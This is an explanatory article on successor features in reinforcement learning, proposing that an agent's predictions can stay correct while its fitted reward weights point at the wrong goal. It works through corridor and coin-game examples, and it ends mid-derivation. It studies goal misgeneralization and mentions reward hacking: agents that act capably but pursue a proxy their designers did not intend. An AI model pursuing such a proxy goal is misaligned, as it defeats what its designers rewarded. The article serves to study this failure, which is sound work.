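# Successor features as a model of transferable skill with a misidentified goal

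## What are successor features, and what does it mean to learn the wrong goal?

Successor features are a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. The technique splits the program's estimate of how good an action is into a prediction of what will follow from the action and a list of weights for how much each predicted event is worth. Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained program keeps its skills in an unfamiliar situation but uses them for something other than what its designers rewarded. AI safety researchers have produced this failure in trained programs. Research on the technique and research on the failure are largely separate, but combining them gives a model small enough to solve by hand that shows exactly how a program might stay competent while pursuing the wrong goal.

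### The terms of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called the agent, and it moves through states. A state describes the present situation fully enough that also knowing the past would not improve a forecast of what comes next. In each state the agent picks an action, and the environment then supplies a new state and a reward, which is a number. The environment's dynamics are the probabilities with which actions lead to new states. A policy is a rule for picking actions in every state.

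The agent tries to maximize its return, which is the sum of all future rewards after discounting. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of ten points counts as 10 if it arrives on the next step, 9 if it arrives one step later, and 8.1 if it arrives a step after that. The value of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows the policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. The agent can use action values to choose what to do. By a classic theorem of Richard Bellman's, an agent that takes the action with the highest Q in every state does at least as well as it would under the original policy.

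Values also satisfy a recursion called the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. An agent can therefore learn values from experience by moving its estimate for each state towards the reward it has just received plus γ times its estimate for the next state. This method is called temporal-difference learning, and it doesn't require a model of the environment.

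An action value combines the dynamics and the rewards into a single number. If the designer moves the reward, many stored values become outdated at once, and the agent has to relearn them even though the dynamics haven't changed. An agent could instead learn the dynamics themselves and simulate the future before each choice. In their review of the field, *Predictive representations*, Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) explain that this approach is flexible but takes a lot of computation. They place the successor representation, the ancestor of successor features, between these two options.

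### Counting future visits

In *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, Dayan (1993) proposed that two states should count as similar if similar states follow them. The successor representation makes this idea precise by listing, for each state, the expected discounted number of future visits to every state under a given policy.

Take a corridor of three states, A, B and C, and a policy that always moves right. The episode ends on arrival at C, and γ is 0.9. From A, the agent reaches B on the next step, which counts as 1, and C on the step after, which counts as 0.9. The whole representation fits in a small table, one row for each starting state:

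| Start | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The count here begins with the next state, the convention that Carvalho and colleagues use. Some texts begin it with the present state; if M is the table above, theirs is I + γM, where I is the identity matrix.)

To get the value of a state, the agent multiplies each entry in its row by the reward for entering the corresponding state, then adds the results. If entering C gives a reward of 10 and entering any other state gives 0, A has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9 and B has a value of 10. If the reward moves from C to B, A's value becomes 10 and B's becomes 0. The agent can calculate these new values from the same table without taking a step.

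The table also follows from the dynamics. If T is the matrix of one-step transition probabilities under the policy, then M = T + γT² + γ²T³ + …, which sums to T(I − γT)⁻¹. In the corridor the series stops after two terms, because no journey lasts longer than two steps.

The table's entries depend on the agent's policy as well as on the corridor. Suppose the policy turns back from B to A half the time. Starting from A, the expected discounted number of visits to B rises to about 1.68, since the agent may pass through B repeatedly, while the entry for C falls from 0.9 to about 0.76. With ten points at C, state A is now worth only about 7.6, even though the corridor hasn't changed. Carvalho and colleagues show the same effect in a larger grid, where the entry for one cell on the shortest path to the goal is 0.16 under a random policy and 0.66 under the optimal one.

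### From states to features

A table with a row and a column for every state is hopeless for a video game, where the states are too many to list. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced visits to states with something coarser. They describe each transition by a short vector of features, φ: measured properties such as "reached the coin" or "hit an obstacle". They then suppose that the expected reward is a weighted sum of the features,

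r = φ·w,

where the vector w gives the reward weight of each feature. This is less restrictive than it looks. Nothing prevents a designer from making the reward itself one of the features, in which case the equation holds trivially. The assumption has bite only when the features are few and someone has fixed them in advance.

Now write φ₁ for the features of the next transition, φ₂ for those of the one after, and so on. All expectations start from state s and action a, with the agent following one fixed policy afterwards. The action value then splits in three lines:

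Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

= E[φ₁·w + γφ₂·w + γ²φ₃·w + …]

= E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]·w = ψ(s, a)·w

The first line defines the action value, the second replaces each reward with φ·w, and the third moves w outside the expectation, which is valid because the weights are the same at every step. This leaves the expected discounted sum of future features, a vector ψ called the successor features of the state and action under the policy. If each feature marks arrival in one particular state, ψ is the successor representation again.

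Successor features have a Bellman equation of their own:

ψ(s, a) = E[φ₁ + γψ(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state and a′ the action the policy takes there. It is the ordinary Bellman equation with features in the place of rewards. Each component of ψ is in effect the value function of a small task in which the only thing that pays is one feature. So, as Barreto and colleagues point out, any method that learns values can in principle learn ψ.

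They illustrate changing weights with an animal that is sometimes thirsty and sometimes hungry, and the same example works in the corridor. Suppose there is water at B and food at C, and the two features are "found water" and "found food". For moving right from A, ψ = (1, 0.9). The Bellman equation gives the same answer: (1, 0) for the step to B, plus 0.9 times (0, 1) for the step from B to C. When the animal is thirsty, its weights might be w = (10, 1), which makes the move worth 10 + 0.9 = 10.9. When it is hungry, with w = (1, 10), the same ψ makes the move worth 1 + 9 = 10.

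ψ captures the dynamics under one policy, and w stores how much each feature is worth. The agent learns the two from different evidence. Any transition can improve ψ, whether or not it yields a reward. The agent learns w from transitions whose reward it has observed, using ordinary supervised learning to find the w for which φ·w best matches those rewards.

This makes the method attractive for transfer, which means using old learning on a new task. Carvalho and colleagues imagine a robot with one policy for opening the fridge and another for opening a drawer. The fridge policy's successor features predict milk and an apple, while the drawer policy's predict a fork and a knife. If milk has a high weight, the fridge policy scores best, with no further practice. An agent uses generalized policy improvement when, in each state, it takes the action with the highest value under any of its stored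 policies. The idea is still current. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) gives the same linear reward and the same recursion as background for behaviour foundation models, which are agents pretrained without rewards that can produce a policy for whatever reward they later receive.

### Two ways to fail in a new situation

A different concern motivated the experiments on wrong goals. An agent can do badly outside its training conditions for quite different reasons, and saying "it generalized poorly" doesn't distinguish between them.

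In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a platform game in which a coin worth ten points was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they placed the coin at random, the agents generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level.

They define goal misgeneralization as what happens when an agent earns low reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward from the one it was trained on. They call the reward used in training the intended objective and the apparent one the behavioural objective. In a capability failure, which they call "capability generalization failure", the agent does nothing sensible at all, such as dying or getting stuck in the platform game.

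Langosco and colleagues give a test for whether an agent is "acting capably" in a new environment. They compare how probable two hypotheses make the paths the agent follows there. The first hypothesis is that the agent is pursuing a reward. The probability of a path is then averaged over many possible reward functions, and under each one, a path is more probable the more of that reward it collects. The second hypothesis is that the agent is a device, meaning a policy drawn from a set of policies without reference to any reward. If the first hypothesis makes the paths more probable on average, but the agent still collects little of the intended reward, the case counts as goal misgeneralization. The result depends on the prior probabilities assigned to rewards and devices, but the test does distinguish purposeful behavior from aimless behavior.

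Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, show both failures in one agent. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start. During training, a partner visits them in the correct order, so the agent earns reward by following it. When the agent's view is turned upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When the partner is replaced with one that takes the spheres in the wrong order, the agent follows it smoothly around the obstacles and loses points, although it can observe the losses. It would have done better by doing nothing. The reward was correct throughout training, which separates this case from specification gaming, where a program exploits a mistake in the reward its designers wrote.

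Shah and colleagues also extend the definition to any learning system and add the condition that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. Otherwise its failure to reach that goal is a capability failure, even if its behavior looks purposeful. They count a system as capable if it needs only a little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. They describe this definition of "capable" as provisional, and it depends heavily on how much tuning counts as "a little".

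### Skill as ψ, goal as w

The proposal to examine is that ψ stands for an agent's skill and w for its goal, and that w can be wrong while ψ is right. Write ψ̂ and ŵ for what the agent has learned, and ψ and w* for the truth about the same policy. The error in its estimate of an action's value is then

ψ̂·ŵ − ψ·w* = ψ·(ŵ − w*) + (ψ̂ − ψ)·ŵ.

The first term on the right is zero when the weights are correct, and the second is zero when the predictions are correct. For the hungry animal at A, moving right is truly worth 10. If it had the thirsty animal's weights, it would estimate 10.9. It would still predict correctly where the water and the food are, and if they lay in opposite directions, it would go straight to the water. If it instead had the correct weights but didn't know about the food beyond B, then ψ̂ would be (1, 0). Its estimate would drop to 1, and it would be unable to find the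 food despite having the right goal.

The split also makes the condition that Shah and colleagues added more precise. In this model, the smallest possible tuning is to replace ŵ with w* and change nothing else. If the agent then does well, the goal was at fault. If it still fails, either its predictions were wrong or it had no stored policy that leads to the intended target.

Both definitions of goal misgeneralization concern behaviour, and Shah and colleagues say explicitly that theirs requires no internal representation of a goal. The successor-feature model does have one, in a separate vector, w, that anyone can read. The agents in the platform game were neural networks trained to map pixels to actions, and nobody built a ψ or a w into them. So it is only a hypothesis that such a network behaves like an agent with good predictions and bad weights.

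No one appears to have published the hypothesis that ψ corresponds to the retained skill and a misfitted w to the misgeneralized goal. Work on successor features has mostly treated w as something the agent is given or can easily fit. Langosco and colleagues come close to the hypothesis when they write that capabilities and goals "roughly correspond" to understanding the dynamics and the reward function. However, they do not mention successor features there, and they are right to call the correspondence rough.

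The closest explicit version of this proposal is in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which considers an agent that plans with a learned transition model, which predicts how states follow each other, and a learned reward model. If the reward model has a systematic bias, improving the transition model can make matters worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal. The present proposal is nearly the same, but uses ψ in place of the transition model. A transition model predicts one step at a time and does not depend on a policy, whereas ψ sums up the whole future under a particular policy. *My AGI threat model*, a LessWrong post, also separates a learned world model from a learned value function, and considers whether the value function matches the reward the agent will actually obtain. But a value function is already the product ψ·w, so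 an error in it could come from either factor.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, model the goals of trained agents as weighted sums of object features. This closely matches the form φ·w, but their model has no counterpart to ψ. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, cite the successor-feature literature for their assumption that reward is linear in known features, and they train policies to be robust to the worst weights compatible with an imperfect reward. They study reward hacking, where the designers' reward is only a stand-in for what they intend, whereas in the coin game the designers supplied the right reward.

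## How does an agent reuse old skills for a new reward?

When the reward weights change, an agent with successor features can revalue all its stored policies at once. It then uses generalized policy improvement (GPI) to choose among them.

### Choosing among stored policies

While it learns its earlier tasks, the agent stores ψ for each policy it acquires. When a new task arrives, it obtains the new weights w. In each state it then computes ψ·w for every stored policy and every action, and takes the action with the highest result:

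π(s) = the action a that maximizes max_i ψ_i(s, a)·w

The agent chooses afresh at every step, so it never commits itself to one stored policy for the whole journey.

Take the thirsty or hungry animal again, and put the water and the food at opposite ends of a corridor, with two cells, D and E, between them. From left to right the order is water, D, E, food. The episode ends when the animal finds either one, and γ is 0.9. The animal has two stored policies. It learned "always left" when it was thirsty, with weights (10, 1), and "always right" when it was hungry, with weights (1, 10). The table gives ψ for each cell and action, with water as the first number and food as the second:

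| Cell and action | ψ under "always left" | ψ under "always right" |
|---|---|---|
| D, left | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| D, right | (0.81, 0) | (0, 0.9) |
| E, left | (0.9, 0) | (0, 0.81) |
| E, right | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The second row has 0.81 because the animal takes a detour. It steps right to E, then follows "always left" back through D and reaches the water on its third step.

Now the animal becomes equally thirsty and hungry, with w = (10, 10). At D the highest product in the table is 10, for going left. At E it is also 10, for going right. The animal therefore walks to the nearer end, which neither stored policy does. "Always left" would earn only 9 from E, and "always right" only 9 from D. The animal now has a better policy than either stored one, without practicing the new task.

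### What the theorems guarantee

Barreto and colleagues proved that this kind of improvement is no accident. Suppose the agent has estimated the action values of its stored policies under the new weights, and no estimate is wrong by more than ε. Write Q_i for the true action value of stored policy i and Q_π for that of the GPI policy. Theorem 1 is then

Q_π(s, a) ≥ max_i Q_i(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ).

If the value estimates are exact, ε is zero and the GPI policy does at least as well from each state as whichever stored policy is best there. With only one stored policy, the theorem reduces to Bellman's policy improvement theorem.

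The proof is easiest to follow when the value estimates are exact. An agent could take some action, choose its next action by GPI, and then switch to whichever stored policy is best from there. This can't be worse than following any one stored policy throughout, because the GPI choice has the highest value that any of them offers. By the same reasoning, the agent loses nothing by repeatedly postponing the switch by one more step. If it postpones the switch for ever, it is following the GPI policy.

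With inexact estimates, each step of this argument leaks a little. Write Qmax for the highest true value among the stored policies, Q̃max for the highest estimated value, and U for one application of the Bellman equation under the GPI policy. Then

UQ̃max ≥ Qmax − γε ≥ Q̃max − (1 + γ)ε.

The first inequality follows from the argument above, with the error discounted by one step. The second holds because Qmax and Q̃max never differ by more than ε. Applying U repeatedly turns Q̃max into Q_π, and the possible losses add up to (1 + γ)ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = (1 + γ)ε/(1 − γ). Going from Q̃max back to Qmax adds one more ε, which brings the total to 2ε/(1 − γ).

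Theorem 1 has an obvious gap: every stored policy might be useless for the new task. Theorem 2 therefore compares the GPI policy with the best policy possible. Let the stored policies be optimal for the weights w₁ to w_n, and let Q_opt be the highest value that any policy can reach under the new weights w. Then

Q_opt(s, a) − Q_π(s, a) ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × min_j ‖w − w_j‖ + ε).

The left-hand side is the agent's loss from relying on old skills. The term min_j ‖w − w_j‖ is the distance from the new weights to the nearest weights the agent has already solved. The factor φ_max, the length of the longest feature vector, converts this distance into a difference in reward. As before, ε covers errors in the estimated values. The factor 2/(1 − γ) adds up the loss over time, so it grows as the agent looks further ahead.

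The distance comes from the difference between the two rewards. If two reward functions differ by at most δ on any transition, swapping one for the other changes both the value of any fixed policy and the best achievable value by at most δ/(1 − γ). A policy that is optimal for the old reward can therefore fall short on the new one by at most 2δ/(1 − γ). Since the rewards are φ·w and φ·w_j, δ is at most φ_max × ‖w − w_j‖. The remaining term comes from Theorem 1, because GPI does nearly as well as that old policy or better.

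The bound is very loose. In the corridor, φ_max is 1 and the weights (10, 10) lie at a distance of 9 from both solved tasks, so the bound allows a loss of 20 × 9 = 180. The actual loss is zero, and the animal could never lose more than 10. The theorem is more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for predicting the loss. Barreto and colleagues use it this way when they suggest that an agent short of memory should store a new ψ only if the new weights are far from those of every task it has solved.

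### Rewards that the features cannot express

Both the original setting and Theorem 2 require the reward to be exactly φ·w. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, dropped that requirement. Let r be any reward at all, let r_i be a stand-in that the features can express, and let r_j be the rewards the agent has already solved. If the agent applies GPI to the stand-in, its loss on r is at most

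2/(1 − γ) × (‖r − r_i‖ + min_j ‖r_i − r_j‖ + ε),

where ‖·‖ now means the largest difference on any state and action. The last two terms play the same part as in Theorem 2. The new one, ‖r − r_i‖, measures how badly the stand-in misprices a transition. If entering cell E also gave the animal three points of shelter, and no feature recorded shelter, this term would be 3.

The same paper shows how to obtain features without designing them, by training the agent on a few base tasks and using their rewards as the features. These features can express any reward that is a weighted sum of the base rewards, and each component of ψ becomes an ordinary action value for one base task. In the paper's experiments, the agent saw a three-dimensional room only through first-person images. The room held four types of object, and each task assigned a reward to each type. On new tasks the agent had a good policy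 almost at once, because it only had to fit w. It also coped with tasks in which some objects carried negative rewards, although every base task had used positive ones. Agents that had to learn each new task by ordinary reinforcement learning sometimes eventually matched or outperformed it.

They then chose base tasks that always gave the third and fourth object types the same reward, so the agent could not express a task in which the two rewards differed. Transfer was worse in some of those tasks, but the drop was generally small.

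A thought experiment in the paper shows that features can express a task even when the agent has no stored policy that can carry it out. If every reward in the base tasks is made negative, the features can still express exactly the same set of rewards as before. But the best policy in every base task is now to stand still, so the agent has stored only ways of standing still. When it is then given a task with positive rewards and perfectly correct weights, there is no reason to expect GPI to help. If it fails, it does so because it lacks the capability, not because it has the wrong goal. The paper leaves open which set of stored policies would be sufficient.

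### Four rooms and a robot arm

Barreto and colleagues ran their first, small experiments in a flat world of four rooms containing twelve objects of three classes. The agent had to reach a goal in the farthest room, collecting good objects and avoiding bad ones on the way. Every 20,000 steps, they drew a new reward between −1 and 1 for each class, so an object worth collecting in one task might be worth avoiding in the next. The agent faced 250 of these tasks in a row.

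The main competitor was probabilistic policy reuse, a method that also keeps old policies and uses them while learning a new one. It has to try an old policy in the new task to find out how well it scores, whereas an agent with successor features can calculate the score from w. The successor-feature agents' average return was more than twice that of policy reuse. Policy reuse averaged about twice the return of plain Q-learning, which starts each task from scratch.

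Agents that learned approximate features from the first 20 tasks reached good performance sooner than agents given features that predicted the rewards perfectly. Barreto and colleagues suggest this was because the learned features were active almost everywhere, which gave ψ more to learn from than a signal that appears only on contact with an object.

In the other experiment, a simulated arm with two joints had to move its tip to a target. There were twelve targets, and the agent trained on four. As it practised one of them, its performance improved on all the others, including the eight it never trained on. But those eight were less new to the agent than this split suggests, because the twelve features were the negated distances to the twelve targets. The agent had therefore been learning to predict its distance from the test targets during training. The experimenters also gave it the correct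 weights for each task, 1 for the current target and 0 for the rest, whereas in the four rooms the agent had to learn its weights from reward.

### From a stored set to a family of policies

A finite set of policies leaves gaps between the weights the agent has solved for, and the agent must search the whole set whenever it acts. Universal successor features remove both problems by making the weights an input to ψ. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) defines them by two conditions. The policy for weights w takes the action that maximizes ψ(s, a, w)·w, and ψ(s, a, w) predicts the features that follow under that policy. The vector w therefore both selects a policy from an infinite family and determines the value of the features that follow.

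To train such a network, the designer draws many weight vectors at random and, for each one, adjusts ψ until it satisfies the Bellman equation for the matching policy. These vectors need not resemble the tasks the agent will face later. For a new task, the agent fits w to some states labelled with their rewards and uses the matching policy. This is called "zero-shot" reinforcement learning because the agent neither practises the task nor plans for it.

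Di Ventura and colleagues compare the error bounds of the two designs. The bound for GPI over a stored set includes the distance from the new reward's weights to the nearest solved weights, the part of the reward that the features miss, and the error in ψ. The bound for universal successor features has no distance term, but one network must represent the consequences of infinitely many policies, and the error in ψ may grow where training was sparse. In their small four-room test, the methods they compared had similar total errors and differed mainly in where the errors came from.

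Universal successor features still need somebody to choose φ, or a separate training objective to learn it. Forward-backward representations avoid that step. They start from m(s, a, s′), which measures how much the policy will visit state s′ after action a, relative to how common s′ is in the training data. This is the successor representation rewritten for worlds with too many states to list. Two networks then split it into a product:

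m(s, a, s′) = F(s, a, z)·B(s′).

The forward network F summarizes where an action leads, and the backward network B summarizes the states where the agent might arrive. The vector z indexes the family of policies, as w did before. If E denotes an average over the states in the training data, the action value for a reward r is

Q(s, a) = E[m(s, a, s′) r(s′)] = F(s, a, z)·E[B(s′) r(s′)] = F(s, a, z)·z,

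provided that the agent sets z to E[B(s′) r(s′)]. The agent can thus compute its task vector as an average over labelled states. Up to a rescaling, B plays the part of φ, F the part of ψ and z the part of w. If the product matched m exactly, the method would recover the best policy for any bounded reward. A product of short vectors can usually only approximate m, and the error returns by that route.

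Behaviour foundation models are pretrained agents of these types. In practice, the task vector has hundreds of components, while the network that turns it into actions has millions of parameters (Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2025, *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*).

### How well the pretrained families perform

Sikchi and colleagues tested four such models on 64 tasks, 45 of which required a simulated humanoid to move in a specified way. To find out whether the family contained better policies than the one the fitted vector selected, they froze the policy network and searched only over the task vector, using the true reward from a few tens of episodes. Performance rose by 10 to 40%. One of their two search methods gained about 40% on the humanoid after 20 episodes, but it required a simulation that could be reset to any earlier state.

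These agents already had a better skill and failed to select it. The successor-feature model attributes this kind of error to w, but the evidence here is mixed. When the researchers repeated the search using the reward that the model had reconstructed from its own features, performance on recorded data also rose. The fitted vector did not cause that part of the gap, which arose because the pretrained policies weren't yet optimal for their own vectors. Searching with the true reward did consistently better, so errors in the reconstructed reward also contributed to the gap.

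Noise can separate the two kinds of error in a forward-backward model. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) added random noise to the observations of a simulated walker. The model misidentified the task when the noise went into B, and misidentified its current state when the noise went into F and the policy. Jeen also found that these models overvalue actions missing from their training data. In a maze whose data contained no leftward moves, the standard model completed neither of its two tasks, while a version that lowered its value estimates for unseen actions completed both. Better task weights would not have fixed this failure, because the error was in the predictions.

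The choice of training vectors also matters. They are usually drawn uniformly from all directions. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, show why this works badly when the vectors have many dimensions. A policy's return on a task is the dot product of its average ψ and the task vector. For a random direction in d dimensions, the expected variance of this return across policies is the total variance of ψ divided by d. When d is large, most random tasks therefore give all achievable policies almost the same return, so the agent learns little from them about which policy is better.

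Bendib and colleagues' remedy is to add up the discounted features along stretches of recorded behaviour and use the direction of each sum as a training task. They tested it on three simulated bodies from ExoRL, a benchmark built on recorded exploration, and gave the agent the rewards of 5,120 states for each test task. The change improved performance by 20% on average, with better results in 13 of 15 comparisons and roughly equal results in the other two. With vectors of 750 or 1,000 components, uniform sampling failed almost completely on two of the bodies, while the new method kept working. Every test was a locomotion task, and Bendib and colleagues note that no sampling scheme can recover a reward outside the span of the features.

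### Optimal for which weights?

All of these methods improve what an agent can do once it has a weight vector. When Barreto and colleagues define success on a new task, they take its weights as given and add in a footnote that the agent will in practice learn them. Theorem 2 accounts for a mistake in the learned weights only as part of ε, because wrong weights distort the estimated action values. If the mistake is large, ε is large, and the theorem guarantees nothing useful about performance on the true task.

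The 2018 bound shows this more directly. Let r be the true reward φ·w*, and let the stand-in r_i be the agent's fitted reward φ·ŵ. The term ‖r − r_i‖ is then the largest reward error that the wrong weights cause on any transition. The agent can shrink the other terms by storing more policies and improving its predictions, but neither reduces this one. The remaining guarantee applies to the reward defined by ŵ. Universal successor features extend that guarantee to every vector in the family, so an agent with the wrong vector retrieves a policy trained for the task that vector specifies.

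Learning another skill can even make the outcome worse. Suppose the animal stands at E and is hungry, so its true weights are w* = (1, 10), but it acts on the thirsty weights ŵ = (10, 1). If it has stored only "always right", the values in the table are 0.81 for going left and 1 for going right, so it goes right and finds the food. If it also learns "always left", the value of going left rises to 9, and it goes left to the water. Its return under ŵ rises from 1 to 9, as Theorem 1 allows, but its return under w* falls from 10 to 0.9.

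## When does training leave the reward weights undetermined?

The hungry animal in the last example went to the water because the example gave it the wrong weights. An agent that fits its own weights to correct rewards can also end up with the wrong weights if several weight vectors predict every labelled reward equally well.

### Fitting the weights is a regression

The agent fits w by ordinary supervised learning, as Barreto and colleagues point out, from labelled transitions that each have features φ and a reward r. The usual method is least squares, which minimizes the average squared error

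E[(r − φ·w)²],

where E averages over the labelled transitions. At the minimum the derivative, −2E[φ(r − φ·w)], is zero, so the best weights satisfy

E[φφᵀ]w = E[φr].

E[φφᵀ] is a square matrix with one row and one column for each feature. The entry in row i and column j is the average product of features i and j. If the matrix has an inverse, the equation has exactly one solution:

w = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹E[φr].

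Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, use this formula to give a pretrained agent its task. Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, call this step task inference. If the inverse exists and the reward is φ·w*, the formula returns w*, and a perfectly trained agent then has the best policy for the task.

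The matrix E[φφᵀ] has no inverse exactly when E[φφᵀ]v = 0 for some nonzero vector v. Multiplying on the left by vᵀ gives E[(φ·v)²] = 0. An average of squares is zero only if every square is zero, so φ·v = 0 on every labelled transition. Adding any multiple of v to the agent's weights therefore changes no predicted reward on the training data, which makes v an undetermined direction. If w* is the true vector, then w* + tv fits the data perfectly for every number t.

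Training can leave the reward weights undetermined because there are too few labels. A matrix built from 500 transitions has a rank of at most 500, so an agent with 750 features and 500 labels must have undetermined directions. More labels can fix this, unless two features always occur together in the labelled data or a feature never occurs there.

### The coin and the end wall

A stripped-down version of the platform game shows what happens when two features always occur together. Suppose an agent learns its skills without any reward, in layouts where the positions of the coin and the end wall vary independently. It learns accurate successor features for reaching either one, wherever they are. Its designers then supply reward labels, but only from levels where the coin stands at the end. Arriving there gives

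φ = (1, b) and r = 1.

The first feature is "reached the coin" and the second is "reached the end wall", where b is the second feature's value at the wall. Every other transition has φ = (0, 0) and r = 0. The designers reward only reaching the coin, so the true weights are w* = (1, 0).

If a fraction p of the labelled transitions are arrivals, the rows of E[φφᵀ] are (p, pb) and (pb, pb²). The second row is b times the first, so the matrix has no inverse. The undetermined direction is (b, −1), because (1, b)·(b, −1) = b − b = 0. The labels impose a single condition on the two weights,

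w₁ + b·w₂ = 1,

and every pair of weights that satisfies it fits the data perfectly. For b = 2, the true weights (1, 0) satisfy it. So do (0, 0.5), which ignore the coin, and (3, −1), under which the coin is worth 3 and the end costs 2.

Because the features have different scales, the values the agent assigns to each event are easier to compare than the weights. The coin alone is worth w₁, and the end alone is worth b·w₂. The labels determine only the sum of these two amounts.

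### Where gradient descent stops

Suppose the agent learns its weights by gradient descent, starting from (0, 0). After each labelled transition it changes w by

η(r − φ·w)φ,

where η is a small step size. Transitions with φ = (0, 0) change nothing. Each arrival changes w by a multiple of (1, b), so the weights always have the form c(1, b). They stop changing when the predicted reward for an arrival is 1, which means c(1 + b²) = 1. The fitted weights are therefore

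ŵ = (1, b)/(1 + b²).

For b = 2, the weights are (0.2, 0.4). The agent values the coin at 0.2 and the end at 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, although reaching the end without the coin earns nothing. Every reward label was correct, and the agent predicts all of them without error.

The scale of the wall feature counts twice. A larger b makes the wall's weight grow faster during fitting, and the agent then multiplies that weight by b again when it prices the end. The end is therefore worth b² times as much as the coin:

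| b | Fitted weights | Coin alone | End alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Every row has the same levels and true reward. The designers could move from one row to another by recording the wall in different units. So the model can't predict which target a trained network will pursue unless somebody measures how strongly the network represents each one.

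Langosco and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without algebra. They argue that goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to produce robust skills, and a proxy that correlates with the intended objective during training. These conditions are not sufficient, and whether the agent learns the proxy then depends mostly on its inductive biases, meaning the tendency of the network and the training algorithm to favour some solutions over others. They expect the learned proxies to use simpler features than the intended objective, or to yield reward more often. In the two-feature model, b crudely represents such a bias.

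The final weights also depend on the starting weights. Gradient descent moves only at right angles to the undetermined direction, so it ends at the perfect fit nearest to where it began. If it starts from the true weights, it stays there. Suppose instead that an earlier task rewarded touching the wall and left the agent with weights (0, 1). With b = 2, the agent now predicts a reward of 2 for an arrival, which is too high, and training moves the weights to (−0.2, 0.6). The coin then has a slightly negative weight, although every coin in the labelled data came with a reward.

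Many practical methods avoid the missing inverse by penalizing large weights. Rupf and colleagues add λ times the squared length of w to the squared error, and they say they do this to ensure the inverse exists. After n arrivals the result is n(1, b)/(λ + n(1 + b²)), which points in the same direction as the gradient-descent solution and approaches it as n grows. The penalty makes the answer unique without adding evidence about the coin, and a different penalty would give a different answer. For b = 2, the perfect fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights is (0, 0.5), so an agent fitted that way would give the coin no value.

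### Features that never occur in the labelled data

If we add a third feature, "touched lava", with a true weight of −5, but the labelled levels contain no lava, the third feature is zero on every labelled transition. Each gradient step multiplies the error by φ, so the third weight stays at its starting value. The undetermined direction in this example is (0, 0, 1).

If the weight on lava starts at zero, the agent is indifferent to lava. Its successor features may still correctly predict how often a route crosses lava, because it learned its skills in other layouts where there might have been plenty, but it would multiply that prediction by zero. A squared penalty on the weights gives the same result, since it pulls every weight towards zero and the data never move this one away. If the designers start the weights at random values, the agent's preference about lava is random too.

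If its reward weights start at zero, an agent can ignore a feature that never occurred in training, but it can't learn to pursue it. The end wall is different because it gets part of the credit for a real reward, so the agent learns to pursue it. Both cases could count as goal misgeneralization, since even an agent that walks through lava to the coin is acting capably and appears to be optimizing a reward that leaves lava out.

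A feature that never occurs is easier to detect than a combination of features that is always zero. Designers can find the first by counting, because its entry on the diagonal of E[φφᵀ] is zero. In the coin levels, both diagonal entries, p and pb², are positive, so each feature looks well covered on its own. Designers find the problem only if they also check combinations of features. With hundreds of learned features, the combination that is always zero may involve many of them and have no obvious name.

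### A different rule gives a different target

Forward-backward models skip the regression and set their task vector to z = E[B r], where B is the backward network. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, introduced the method and also worked out how it relates to successor features. The forward network F does not contain the successor features of B itself. It contains those of Σ⁻¹B, where Σ = E[BBᵀ] is an average over the pretraining data. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates this result. Since the agent acts on F·z, it behaves as if the reward were

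B·Σ⁻¹z.

Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, call this expression the "implicit reward estimation". The implied weights are therefore Σ⁻¹E[B r], which has the same form as the least-squares formula. Bendib and colleagues list both rules for fitting a task to a set of labelled samples. Least squares takes its matrix from the labelled data, whereas the forward-backward rule takes it from the pretraining data. In the coin example, the pretraining layouts separate the coin from the end, so Σ has an inverse and the rule gives a single answer, even though infinitely many weight vectors fit the labels.

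To find that answer, suppose B consists of the same two features. Let p_c be the fraction of pretraining transitions that reach the coin, p_e the fraction that reach the end, and q the fraction that reach both at once. The rows of Σ are (p_c, bq) and (bq, b²p_e), and the labelled average E[B r] is some multiple k of (1, b). Write x for what the coin alone is worth and y for what the end alone is worth, so that x = w₁ and y = b·w₂. The equation Σw = k(1, b) becomes

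p_c·x + q·y = k

q·x + p_e·y = k.

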